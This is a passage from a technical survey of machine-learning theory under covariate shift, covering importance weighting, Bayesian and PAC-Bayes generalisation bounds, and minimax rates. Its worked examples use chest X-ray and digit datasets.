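The chest X-rays show how large the increase can be. Pneumonia was 33 percentage points more common in the Mount Sinai scans than in the NIH scans. If a representation has exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses it predicts pneumonia equally often at both, so its two error rates add up to at least 33 percentage points and λ is at least 0.33. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a bound that measures the lack of overlap directly and treats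 the error from information the representation discards as unobservable.

### A simple program behind the labels

The third kind of assumption is that the true labelling rule is simple. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning, the learner considers all computer programs and gives short ones more initial weight. If a short program generates the labels, the learner's total error is small for any sequence of inputs. This procedure is uncomputable. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a similar bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks.

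The premises are as follows. The labels are "yes" or "no", and a fixed probabilistic rule generates each label from its input. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all parameter settings in a box. After each label, it updates this distribution by Bayes' rule and predicts the next label with the average of all the networks' probabilities. The inputs may come in any order and from any source, so a sequence may begin with inputs from Q and switch to P.

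The bound concerns the log loss. A prediction that gives the correct label probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a coin flip, 0.015 bits at p = 0.99 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01. Let ℓᵢ be the learner's expected loss on the i-th input and ℓᵢ* that of a reference network with parameters θ*. Then for any θ* in the box and any tolerance ε,

ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ ≤ C(θ*, ε) + nε + ℓ₁* + … + ℓₙ*.

C is the number of bits it takes to pick out the reference network from the prior:

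C(θ*, ε) = −log₂(share of the box whose networks match θ* to within ε).

A network matches θ* only if its log-probabilities differ from those of θ* by at most ε bits on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the sequence.

Under Bayes' rule, the product of the probabilities the learner gives to successive labels equals the average probability that networks in the prior give to the whole sequence. The matching networks make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each gives the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that θ* does. Taking logarithms proves the bound.

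For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, between −5 and 5, and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) for inputs x between −10 and 10. At ε = 0.01, C is at most about 12.8 bits. Over n = 10,000 inputs, nε adds 100 bits, so a smaller tolerance gives a lower total. At ε = 0.00014, C + nε is about 20 bits, or 0.002 bits per input.

If x had no limit, C would be infinite, because any difference in θ would produce a large difference in log-probability for large enough x. Bushnaq recommends excluding inputs that cannot occur, such as images above a certain brightness. A network with a million parameters that each required 12.8 bits would have a C of 12.8 million bits. The bound would then be vacuous for sequences shorter than 12.8 million inputs, since predicting by coin flip has a loss of only 1 bit per input. C can be much smaller if many parameter settings compute the same function.

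The bound is also large unless it uses a reference network that predicts well both before and after the change of inputs, because that network's losses are the last terms of the bound. These losses have the same role as λ, and measuring them on inputs from P requires labels from P.

### Just after the inputs change

A limit on the total loss does not limit the loss on the first inputs after a change. Suppose the learner already predicts perfectly on younger patients and sees a million of their scans, followed by 1,000 scans of older patients. Suppose also that each older patient's scan is of a different type, and that the network has a separate parameter for each type, whose sign determines the label. The million scans carry no information about these signs, so the learner gives both labels equal probability on all 1,000 scans and loses 1 bit on each.

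The networks that match the true rule make up 2^(−1,000) of the prior, so C is 1,000 bits, and the learner's total loss exactly equals the bound. Averaged over the sequence, the loss is only 0.001 bits per scan. If the older patients' scans were mixed in at random, the loss on a typical scan would be about the same. But just after the change, the learner's predictions are no better than coin flips.

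The learner in Bushnaq's bound also receives the correct label after every prediction and keeps updating. When one of the 1,000 types recurs, the learner predicts its label correctly. If a hospital installs a finished network and gives it no new labels, the network does not improve, and in this example its predictions for older patients would remain no better than chance.

The argument also works for other priors, so we can bound the loss after the distribution changes by restarting the argument at that point. The new prior is the learner's distribution over networks after training. If this prior gives total probability p to the networks that match a perfect reference network on every input, the learner loses at most log₂(1/p) bits in total on all future inputs. Even if it stops updating, it gives the correct label a probability of at least p on each input. This is a strong guarantee from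 the first new input when p = 0.99, but p = 0.001 allows a loss of about 10 bits, which is enough for several confident mistakes.

Accuracy on the new inputs therefore depends on how many of the networks that fit the samples also label those inputs correctly, weighted by the prior. The samples cannot determine this, because a different prior over the same networks can favour t₂ over t₁. The analysis also does not directly apply to real networks, because gradient descent returns one network instead of averaging over all of them. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C in practice. He asks whether stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a random walk through the parameters that researchers use to estimate a similar volume for the training distribution, could also estimate the volume of networks that match on every input.

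## Does a large network need importance weighting?

Shimodaira's analysis implies that, with many samples, weighting improves a fit only if no model in the family matches the true relation between input and label. A function that gives the best prediction for every input has the lowest risk under both P and Q, so a learner with enough samples from Q can find it without weights, as long as P and Q overlap.

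Suppose inputs from Q follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, P is the same Gaussian shifted to mean 1, and the true value is y = x². The best straight line under Q is the constant 1, and the best under P is 2x. Their mean squared errors under P are 7 and 2. As the number of samples grows, the error under P of a learner that fits lines approaches 7 without weights and 2 with them. If the learner fits quadratics instead, x² is the best choice under both distributions, so weighting makes no difference in the limit.

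A class of models is well-specified if it contains the true relation between input and label, and misspecified if it doesn't. The case against importance weighting is that a large network can represent almost any function, so the class of models it defines should be close to well-specified.

### What weighting costs when the model is right

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study the method that picks the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. With Gaussian noise this is ordinary least squares. They prove that for a well-specified model and large enough n, the excess risk under P is at most, up to a constant and a logarithm,

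Tr(I_P · I_Q⁻¹)/n.

Here I_Q is the Fisher information under Q, a matrix that measures how precisely samples from Q determine the parameters. I_P measures how much parameter errors matter under P, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For a straight line with an intercept, noise of variance 1 and a Gaussian shifted by μ, the trace is 2 + μ². It rises from 2 without a shift to 3 at μ = 1, where 15,000 samples from Q give the same accuracy as 10,000 from P. The same calculation for weighted least squares gives d₂·(2 + μ²), which is 8.2 at μ = 1 and 328 at μ = 2. When the model is correct, weighting therefore requires d₂ times as many samples for the same accuracy.

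The difference is even larger if P has the same centre as Q but ten times the standard deviation. Then d₂ is infinite, and so is the variance of the weighted fit in the large-sample formula. The trace for the unweighted fit is 101, so it needs about fifty samples from Q for each one it would need from P. This fit extrapolates a line from the middle of P to its edges. If the true relation bends near the edges, the fit will be wrong there, and the samples from Q are unlikely to reveal the error.

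Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it knows P and Q exactly. They argue that the result matters in practice because modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. However, their theorem doesn't cover large networks. It requires an invertible Fisher information matrix, which rules out models where many parameter settings compute the same function. It also requires n to exceed a threshold that grows with the number of parameters d. In their logistic regression example the threshold grows as d⁴, although they say it may not be tight.

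Ge and colleagues show that the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer when the model is misspecified. They give a bound for the weighted fit that requires w to have a maximum, and construct a case where no algorithm achieves a better rate.

### Kernel regression

Kernel methods are closer to large networks, because they can have infinitely many parameters. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the function's norm. Depending on the kernel, it can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible functions.

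The bound holds for any weights v(x) that average 1 under Q. As n grows, the fitted function tends to the best approximation in the class under the distribution v·Q, which is Q when v = 1 and P when v = w. If the class is misspecified, the bound includes the distance between the best approximations under v·Q and under P, and more samples do not reduce this distance. For the lines 1 and 2x, the mean squared distance under P is 5, the difference between their errors under P of 7 and 2.

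In a well-specified class, every choice of v leads to the same function, so one can choose v to keep the variance low. Equal weights are then a reasonable choice, although the shift still loosens the bound. If w has a maximum, the bound for the unweighted fit is up to √(sup w) times what it would be if P and Q were equal.

Exact weights can also slow convergence. In one case covered by Gogolashvili and colleagues, the root mean squared error shrinks like n^(−1/3) if w is bounded and like n^(−1/4) if it isn't, so halving the error takes 8 times as many samples in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. A cap on the weights that rises with n brings the rate back almost to n^(−1/3). These results require all moments of w to be finite and to grow roughly no faster than factorials. A shifted Gaussian doesn't meet this condition, because the k-th moment of w grows like exp(k²μ²/2).

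Large models can also be misspecified. Gogolashvili and colleagues give the example of a class of smooth functions when the true function is not smooth. A more common case may be a hospital that keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains only a new last layer. The trained part is then a linear model with fixed features, and weighting can matter for it as much as for the straight lines above.

### The effect of weights fades during training

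Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting on networks that can fit their training data perfectly. In their main experiment, they trained a convolutional network on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and recorded the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

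Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. The dependence later faded, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weights. This also held for cats and dogs in the test set, images of the eight other classes, and random noise. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not quite comparable, because each of the 17 labels was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some randomness.

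The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning. For the most extreme weights, this took over 100 epochs, while practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Many networks in use may therefore stop training while the weights still affect the result.

Perhaps weights should have no effect when classifying cats and dogs with clean labels, since a picture of a cat shows a cat however common cats are. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, so an image of a cat had a 5% chance of being labelled "dog". If dogs have 20 times the weight of cats, predicting "dog" for every image then minimises the weighted error, because 0.05 × 20 is more than 0.95. The network instead memorised the flipped labels, and the weights again had little effect. This is stronger evidence against weighting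 than the experiment with clean labels, because here the best prediction depends on the weights.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved an effect of importance weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not. Removing images of one class changed the predictions, and reweighting the loss didn't undo that change.

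All of these experiments weighted whole classes, which corrects for label shift. None tested weights that vary from input to input, as under covariate shift, but the explanation for why the effect of weighting fades applies to both kinds of weights.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin y·f(x). For large margins this is close to e^(−m). A sample with weight w then contributes

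w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so weighting a sample by 256 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 256, or 5.5. If the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies every sample correctly, the network can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its outputs. The margins grow without limit, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less.

For example, consider a negative sample at x = −1 with weight 1 and a positive sample at x = +1 with weight 256. The model is f(x) = ax + b, so its decision boundary is at −b/a. With the loss e^(−m), where m is the margin, and with a and b starting at zero, gradient descent with very small steps gives the negative sample a margin of ln(1 + 2t) and the positive sample a margin of ln(1 + 512t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The boundary starts close to the negative sample and moves to −0.70 at t =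 1, −0.34 at t = 100, −0.22 at t = 10,000 and −0.16 at t = 1,000,000. Whatever the weights, it approaches 0, the midpoint between the samples.

Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro proved that, for linear models on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. This result motivated Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The limit depends only on where the points are. Removing images can change which points are nearest to the boundary, so it can have an effect when reweighting them does not.

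It also explains the effect of L2 regularisation, which stops the margins from growing. In the two-point example with an importance weight of 256, a penalty of λ(a² + b²) leaves the boundary at −0.55 for λ = 0.1, at −0.32 for λ = 0.001 and at −0.19 for λ = 0.000001. How far the weight moves the boundary therefore depends on λ, and Byrd and Lipton object that nobody knows which λ gives the right correction. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters, so it doesn't stop the weight's effect from fading. Byrd and Lipton have no clear explanation for the effect of batch normalisation, because networks trained with it still had large parameters in their last layer.

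### How weights can still matter

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend this theory to weighted losses. For linear models on separable data, they prove that the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln t whatever the weights. The weights affect only the constant, which is smaller when the points nearest the boundary have the largest weights. If no linear model separates the data, the weights permanently change part of the solution. For networks without biases that separate the data, they prove that the smallest margin tends to its largest possible value as a penalty shrinks to zero, again whatever the weights. This margin is measured after scaling the parameter vector to length 1.

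They also give a bound under covariate shift. For a network with L layers and inputs of length at most r, the error rate under P is at most

(1/n)·Σ w(xᵢ)·[1 if sample i has a margin below γ] + r·√d₂ / (γ·L^((L−1)/2)·√n),

plus a smaller term for the confidence level. It has the same factor √d₂ as the weighted norm-based bounds. (The confidence term does not contain the largest density ratio, although the usual proof would put it there.)

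Once every margin exceeds γ, the sum is zero for any density ratio. The weights used in training then affect the bound only through the size of the margins. If training stops earlier, some samples still have margins below γ. Training with w tends to give samples with large density ratios larger margins, so samples that remain below γ add less to the sum. This is a reason to expect weighting to help, but it doesn't prove that it does, because it compares only upper bounds. Xu and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on small synthetic datasets, using networks with five hidden units.

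Changing the loss function can make the effect of the weights permanent. In the two-point example, if 1/m replaces e^(−m) for large margins, gradient descent makes the margin of the positive sample about ∛256, or 6.3, times that of the negative one. The boundary settles near −0.73 and stays there as training continues, because the weight now multiplies the margin instead of adding a constant to it. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, credit Wang and colleagues with an analysis of weighted classifiers trained on polynomial losses of this kind.

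Lai and Muthukumar study linear models with far more coefficients than samples. Their data contain a real feature and a spurious one, such as the background of a photograph. The spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority group and disagrees with it in the minority group. The model fits every label exactly, so all the squared losses are zero and weighting them would change nothing. The method instead changes the labels the model has to fit. With 190 majority and 10 minority samples, for example, it can divide each ±1 label by its group's share of the data, which gives ±1.05 for the majority and ±20 for the minority.

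If the two features are equally strong, the error rate in a group with n_b samples is roughly

exp(−C·α_b·n_b·R²/d),

where R is the strength of the signal, d is the number of coefficients, C is a constant, and α_b is the group's share of the sum of squared labels. With ordinary labels, α_b·n_b is 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. With the rescaled labels it is 9.5 for both. The exponent for the minority therefore becomes 19 times as large, and the exponent for the majority becomes 19 times as small. Upper and lower bounds agree on this formula up to constants, if d grows somewhat faster than n².

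In a simulation with these group sizes and 100,000 coefficients, the error of the worse group fell as the minority labels grew to ±20, but with larger labels the majority became the worse group. Larger minority labels help if P contains many minority cases, but they raise the average error if P is the same as Q. Adding an L2 penalty changed the error rates only through the constant C, so here, unlike in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, enlarging the labels works without a penalty.

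### What no method can avoid

Some of the error that a distribution shift adds is unavoidable, whatever the method. The minimax rate is how fast the best possible method's error shrinks as the sample size grows, on the hardest problems in a given set.

Suppose that w is at most B. A hard case is a P that is spread evenly over a region to which Q gives probability 1/B. Only about n/B samples land in that region. If the function's values elsewhere say nothing about its values there, no method can do better than it would with n/B samples from P. For functions of smoothness β on d-dimensional inputs, the mean squared error then shrinks no faster than

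(n/B)^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Ge and colleagues report that Ma, Pathak and Wainwright proved that unweighted kernel ridge regression attains the minimax rate for many kernels when w has a maximum and the penalty is chosen properly. The penalty matters because a fit tuned for Q smooths too little where samples are scarce. With β = d = 1 and B = 5, the bound E_P g² ≤ sup w · E_Q g² guarantees only that such a fit's error under P is at most 5 times its error under Q. In the formula above, the error increases by a factor of only 5^(2/3), or about 2.9.

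Ma and colleagues obtained the minimax rate with capped weights when only d₂ is finite. They also proved that unweighted empirical risk minimisation can be suboptimal for kernel classes, so the claim that maximum likelihood is all you need doesn't extend from small parametric models to these larger classes, even when well-specified.

Kpotufe and Martinet's transfer exponent also covers density ratios without a maximum. It compares P and Q on small balls instead of at single points. The exponent is τ if, for some constant c, every input x that P can produce and every small radius r,

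Q(ball of radius r around x) ≥ c · r^τ · P(ball of radius r around x).

If w has a maximum, τ is 0. A larger τ means that Q can become scarce more quickly around some inputs.

To see how τ enters the rate, suppose that we estimate the function at x by averaging the labels within distance r. If the function has smoothness β of at most 1, the squared bias is about r^(2β). If P gives the ball a probability of about r^d, at least about n·r^(d+τ) samples fall in it, so the variance is at most about 1/(n·r^(d+τ)). Choosing r to balance the two gives a squared error of

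n^(−2β/(2β+d+τ)).

The shift slows this rate as much as τ extra input dimensions would. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, Kpotufe and Martinet showed that a nearest-neighbour classifier attains the minimax rate in their setting without weights. Importance weighting is therefore not the cause of the slow rate.

The exponent describes the worst input, so it can be too pessimistic for a particular pair of distributions. For example, if P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q has density 2x there, then w is 1/(2x), d₂ is infinite and τ is 1. For β = 1, the squared error at x = 0 shrinks like n^(−1/2), which matches the formula. But only inputs near 0 are affected, and the squared error averaged over P still shrinks like n^(−2/3), up to a logarithm, which is the rate without a shift.

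### Neural networks with several sampling distributions

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, derive minimax rates for regression with ReLU networks. The samples come from several sampling distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, which may differ in size and noise but share the same true function. The function must be a composition of simpler functions, each with smoothness p and at most K inputs. The mean squared error under P then shrinks, up to logarithms, like

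n_eff^(−2p/(2p+K)), where n_eff = Σⱼ nⱼ / ((1 + sⱼ)·vⱼ).

Here nⱼ is the number of samples from Qⱼ, vⱼ is their noise variance, and sⱼ measures the mismatch between Qⱼ and P. The number of pixels does not appear in the exponent. With p = K = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times as many samples.

The number sⱼ comes from an assumption about the density ratio wⱼ = P/Qⱼ. For every real number t,

E[exp(t·(wⱼ − 1))] ≤ exp(sⱼ²·t²/2),

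where the average is under Qⱼ. This means that very large weights must be at least as rare as very large values of a Gaussian variable. Every density ratio with a maximum meets this condition. A Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation does not, although its d₂ is only 2.7, because the left-hand side is infinite for every positive t. The assumption is therefore much stronger than a finite d₂.

In the hospital example with 10% older patients in Q, the smallest valid s is 1.9. With a noise variance of 1, 10,000 samples have an n_eff of about 3,450, close to the 3,600 given by n/d₂. With 1% older patients, s is about 16 and n_eff is about 580, while n/d₂ is 400. Samples from P have s = 0 and count in full, so adding 1,000 of them in the 10% case would raise n_eff from about 3,450 to about 4,450.

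The method divides each weight by the noise variance and caps very large density ratios. An adaptive version estimates the noise and the density ratios, which adds the mean squared errors of the estimated ratios to the bound. With enough unlabelled data, these errors can be small enough to leave the rate unchanged. A lower bound shows that no other method has a better rate over the whole set of problems, up to logarithmic factors.

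With p = K = 2 and the hospital's 10,000 samples, the logarithmic factor in the upper bound is about 2,300, while n_eff^(−2/3) is 0.0044. Their product is about 10 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the bound is vacuous for a function with values between −1 and 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest weighted error, and it limits the number of non-zero parameters to well below the number of samples when n is large. It does not cover the much larger networks that Byrd and Lipton trained to fit every label.

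### When to weight

Few models are exactly right, so whether to use weights usually depends on how wrong the model is and how many samples there are. Suppose that the model is a straight line, the true relation is a line plus c·x², the noise has variance 1, and the two input distributions are Gaussians shifted by one standard deviation. For small c, the mean squared error beyond that of the best line under P is about 5c² + 3/n without weights and 8.2/n with them. Weighting is better once n exceeds about 1/c², which is 100 samples for c = 0.1 and 10,000 for c = 0.01. If c is 0, weighting always increases the error. The number of samples needed rises with the variance of the weights, so a severe mismatch between the distributions can make weighting worse even for a model that is clearly wrong.

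Importance weighting will probably have little lasting effect on a large network trained on the logistic loss until it fits every label. To make the weights matter, one can stop training early, penalise large parameters, resample the data or use a different loss. How much correction each method gives depends on its settings, which one can choose by the weighted error on held-out samples if the effective sample size is large enough.

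However well the network fits its training data, the held-out error must still be weighted, because the unweighted average estimates the risk under Q, the distribution the samples come from.

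## Are the bounds tight enough to certify real networks?

The norm-based bounds were vacuous for deep networks even without importance weights. PAC-Bayes bounds are the main alternative, and some are non-vacuous when P and Q are the same. Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, report such bounds for networks with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images).

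### The PAC-Bayes bound

Most PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution, although Biggs and Guedj's apply to a single network. Before seeing the samples, one fixes a prior π, which is a distribution over networks. After training, one chooses a second distribution ρ, called the posterior, which may depend on the samples in any way. Write R(ρ) and R̂(ρ) for the average risk and average empirical risk of a network drawn from ρ. For any constant γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, a theorem of McAllester gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every ρ at once,

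R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ)/γ + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n).

KL(ρ‖π) is the average of ln(ρ/π) under ρ. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as ρ moves away from π, so the bound depends on how far training moves the distribution, not on the size of the hypothesis class.

The proof has three steps. For one fixed network, the inequality e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2 shows that

exp( n·[2γ(1 − γ)·R − 2(1 − γ)·R̂] )

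averages at most 1 over draws of the samples. It still averages at most 1 if the network comes from π, because π doesn't depend on the samples. By Markov's inequality, its average over π is then at most 1/δ in all but a share δ of draws. Finally, for any function φ of the network, the average of φ under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under π. Taking φ to be the exponent above gives the theorem.

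Suppose that networks drawn from ρ err on 5% of 10,000 samples on average and that the divergence is 100. With the best γ, about 0.77, the risk is at most 9.4% at 95% confidence. Choosing γ from a list of k values after seeing the data adds ln k to ln(1/δ). The bound applies to the average risk of networks drawn from ρ. A majority vote of these networks has risk at most 2R(ρ), because at least half of them are wrong whenever the vote is wrong.

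### Priors fitted on part of the data

The difficulty is to keep the divergence small. If π and ρ are Gaussians over the network's parameters with the same standard deviation σ, then

KL(ρ‖π) = (squared distance between their centres) / (2σ²).

Suppose training moves each of a million parameters by 0.01 from its random starting value. The squared distance is then 100, and with σ = 0.03 the divergence is about 56,000. This makes the bound vacuous for 10,000 samples. A larger σ lowers the divergence but adds noise to every parameter, and too much noise ruins the network's predictions.

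A prior may depend on data as long as that data plays no part in evaluating the bound. Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, build such a prior using a procedure from Dziugaite and colleagues. They train a network for one epoch on a random share α of the samples and centre the prior on the resulting weights. They then continue training on all the samples, centre the posterior on the final weights, and evaluate the bound on the remaining share 1 − α. If the continued training moves the weights by a squared distance of 0.18, the divergence falls from 56,000 to 100.

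If the second stage didn't move the weights, the divergence would be zero and the bound would amount to an ordinary test on held-out samples. A fitted prior brings the bound closer to such a test, but still lets the final network learn from the held-out samples. A larger α gives a better prior but leaves fewer samples for the bound.

### Putting in the importance weights

McAllester's theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, while a weighted loss can be as large as the maximum weight M. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore divide the weighted loss by M, apply the theorem, and multiply the result by M again:

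R_P(ρ) ≤ R̂_w(ρ)/γ + M·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n).

The weighted error R̂_w keeps its size, but the complexity term is now M times as large.

The second moment d₂ can replace M here, as it did for one fixed model. In the first step of the proof, the average squared weighted loss is at most d₂. Keeping d₂ in the exponent gives, for any constant c > 0 fixed in advance,

R_P(ρ) ≤ R̂_w(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(cn) + c·d₂/2.

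With the best c, the margin is √(2d₂·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n), which is finite even if the weights have no maximum. The table compares the two versions in the hospital example, with 10,000 samples, a divergence of 100, a weighted error of 5% and 95% confidence.

| Share of older patients in Q | M | d₂ | Bound using M | Bound using d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shift) | 1 | 1 | 9.4% | 19% |
| 10% | 5 | 2.8 | 19% | 29% |
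| 1% | 50 | 25 | vacuous (113%) | 77% |

The version with M is better when the network is accurate and the weights are moderate, because it uses the fact that a small risk implies a small variance. Neither version is much use in the last row.

### Does the mismatch add or multiply?

In the weighted bound, the mismatch multiplies the sampling error. Other bounds add a separate term for the mismatch, so the complexity term stays as it was. Germain and colleagues have published PAC-Bayes bounds of both kinds, and both start from the same decomposition. Draw two networks independently from ρ. Let d be the probability that they disagree on an input, and e the probability that both are wrong. With two classes, networks that disagree include exactly one that is wrong, so

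R(ρ) = d/2 + e.

Measuring d requires no labels, so unlabelled inputs from P are enough to estimate the disagreement under P, d_P. The joint error e_P does require labels from P. The multiplicative bound replaces it with M times the joint error under Q:

R_P(ρ) ≤ d_P/2 + M·e_Q.

The additive bound starts from the risk under Q and adds the change in each part:

R_P(ρ) ≤ R_Q(ρ) + |d_P − d_Q|/2 + |e_P − e_Q|.

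Estimating these quantities from samples adds a term to each bound, which grows with M·KL/n in the multiplicative bound and with KL/n in the additive one. But the last term of the additive bound, much like the λ of Ben-David and colleagues, cannot be computed without labels from P.

In the hospital example, suppose all networks from ρ make the same mistakes, on half of the older patients. Older patients make up 10% of Q, so the error under Q is 5%. The networks never disagree, so the multiplicative bound is 5 × 5% = 25%, which is the true risk. The additive bound is also 25%, but 20 points of it come from the term that requires labels. If the networks instead made all their mistakes on younger patients, with the same 5% error under Q, their risk under P and the weighted error would both be 2.8%. The multiplicative bound would still be 25%, because it applies the largest weight to every mistake.

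### Twenty-five bounds and no values

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 papers with bounds for a model that has labelled samples from Q and only unlabelled inputs from P. None of the papers computed the value of its whole bound. Some computed parts of their bounds, generally for models simpler than neural networks.

In 22 of the 25, the bound contains a term that nobody can estimate without labels from P, even under covariate shift and overlap. Many bounds also use a distance defined as a maximum over all models in the class. For a neural network, one can only search for that maximum, and an incomplete search underestimates it, so the computed bound is no longer an upper limit on the error.

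Three bounds passed both checks in principle: Zhang and colleagues' bound, which is based on how much the average of a smooth function can differ between P and Q; Cortes and colleagues' importance-weighted bound; and Germain and colleagues' multiplicative bound. The first two relied on measures of the size of the hypothesis class that are intractable or far too large for networks, so Breitholtz and Johansson replaced those measures with the PAC-Bayes complexity term.

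For the first bound, they measured the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average kernel features of P and Q that kernel mean matching tries to reduce. This bound adds the MMD to the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound and can be computed without overlap. But it assumes that the average loss at each input is a smooth enough function for the kernel, which nobody can test where Q produces no samples. The fourth bound they tested was Germain and colleagues' additive one. For analysis, they computed its last term using labels from P.

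### Digits and chest X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks that favour the bounds. In both, P and Q overlap and the largest density ratio is about 11.

In the digit task, the network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in a mix of MNIST and MNIST-M, a version with patches of photographs blended into the digits. For the digit 0, Q contains 11/12 of the MNIST images and 1/12 of the MNIST-M images. The share of MNIST-M images in Q rises by 1/12 with each digit, up to 10/12 for the digit 9. P consists of the remaining images. An MNIST-M image of a 0 is eleven times as common under P as under Q, so its weight is 11, but most weights are much smaller. If the two datasets have equal numbers of each digit, d₂ is only 2.9. The weighted bound still multiplies the complexity term by the largest weight, 11.

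The X-ray task uses two public collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Q contains all of CheXpert and 20% of ChestX-ray14, 246,072 images in total. P contains the remaining 80% of ChestX-ray14, which is 89,696 images. The network has to recognise scans labelled "No Finding", usually from images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

In this task, the importance weight is 0 for CheXpert images, which never occur under P, and 11 for ChestX-ray14 images. Weighting therefore discards CheXpert and averages over the roughly 22,400 ChestX-ray14 images in Q, which are labelled samples from P. The weighted bound is then the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for those images. Q and P overlap only because someone had already labelled a fifth of the target collection.

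Breitholtz and Johansson trained three architectures on each task: LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network, and the much larger ResNet50. They didn't adapt the training to P. They repeated most experiments with five random seeds and estimated the averages over ρ from five pairs of sampled networks.

With priors that used no data, all four bounds were above 1. With fitted priors they became much tighter, and some fell below 1. The additive bound was the tightest on both tasks. The weighted bound was almost as tight, and was the tightest of those that can be computed without labels from P. The multiplicative bound was generally larger than these two. Early in training, the distance between the input distributions made up most of the MMD bound, and no choice of network can reduce that distance.

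The weighted bound succeeds soon after the second stage of training begins because the posterior is still very close to the prior, so the divergence is small. The weighted error equals the error under P on average. The bound is therefore close to a weighted test on held-out samples, and its success provides little evidence of how well the theory handles a network that has trained for long.

The divergence and all the bounds grew as training continued. The network with the lowest bound was generally not the one with the lowest error under P, so the bounds were not a reliable guide to when to stop training. They tended to be lower for the architectures that performed better, although Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive. Larger images seemed to reduce ResNet50's error but didn't consistently lower its bound.

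Some of the looseness is avoidable. Breitholtz and Johansson tried only seven values of γ, with none between 0.5 and 0.99, where the best value often lies when the error and the divergence are small. In the example with a 5% error and no shift, using only their values raises the bound from 9.4% to 12%, before adding the small penalty for trying several values.

A more serious limitation is that they assumed exact weights. They knew how they had mixed the datasets, but a hospital would have to estimate the weights from images, and they warn that even a small error in the weights could change the bound considerably. Overlap can also fail completely, as it does in a common benchmark that moves from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. It holds by definition if P is a subgroup of Q, such as the women among all patients with some condition. Breitholtz, in *Towards practical and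 provable domain adaptation*, concludes that a new approach might be needed and turns to learning with privileged information, which is available during training but not when the model is used.

### Can the measures at least rank networks?

A bound that is too large to certify an error rate could still be useful if it were lower for networks that generalise better. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested 40 measures for this property, including several that come from generalisation bounds.

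Nakai and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using many combinations of optimiser, learning rate, batch size and other settings. They tested each network on CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions to the test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which turns each image into a sequence of slightly perturbed ones. The classes and the task stay the same, so only the inputs change, although they didn't check separately that the relation between image and label is unaffected. They computed every measure from the original CIFAR-10 data alone.

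The score compares networks that differ in only one setting. It is 1 if the measure always ranks them by their generalisation gap, 0 if the ranking is no better than chance, and −1 if it is always reversed. The gap here is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on the test images. The table gives averages over the three architectures.

| Measure | Clean test images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
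|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance from initialisation | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Inverse margin | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
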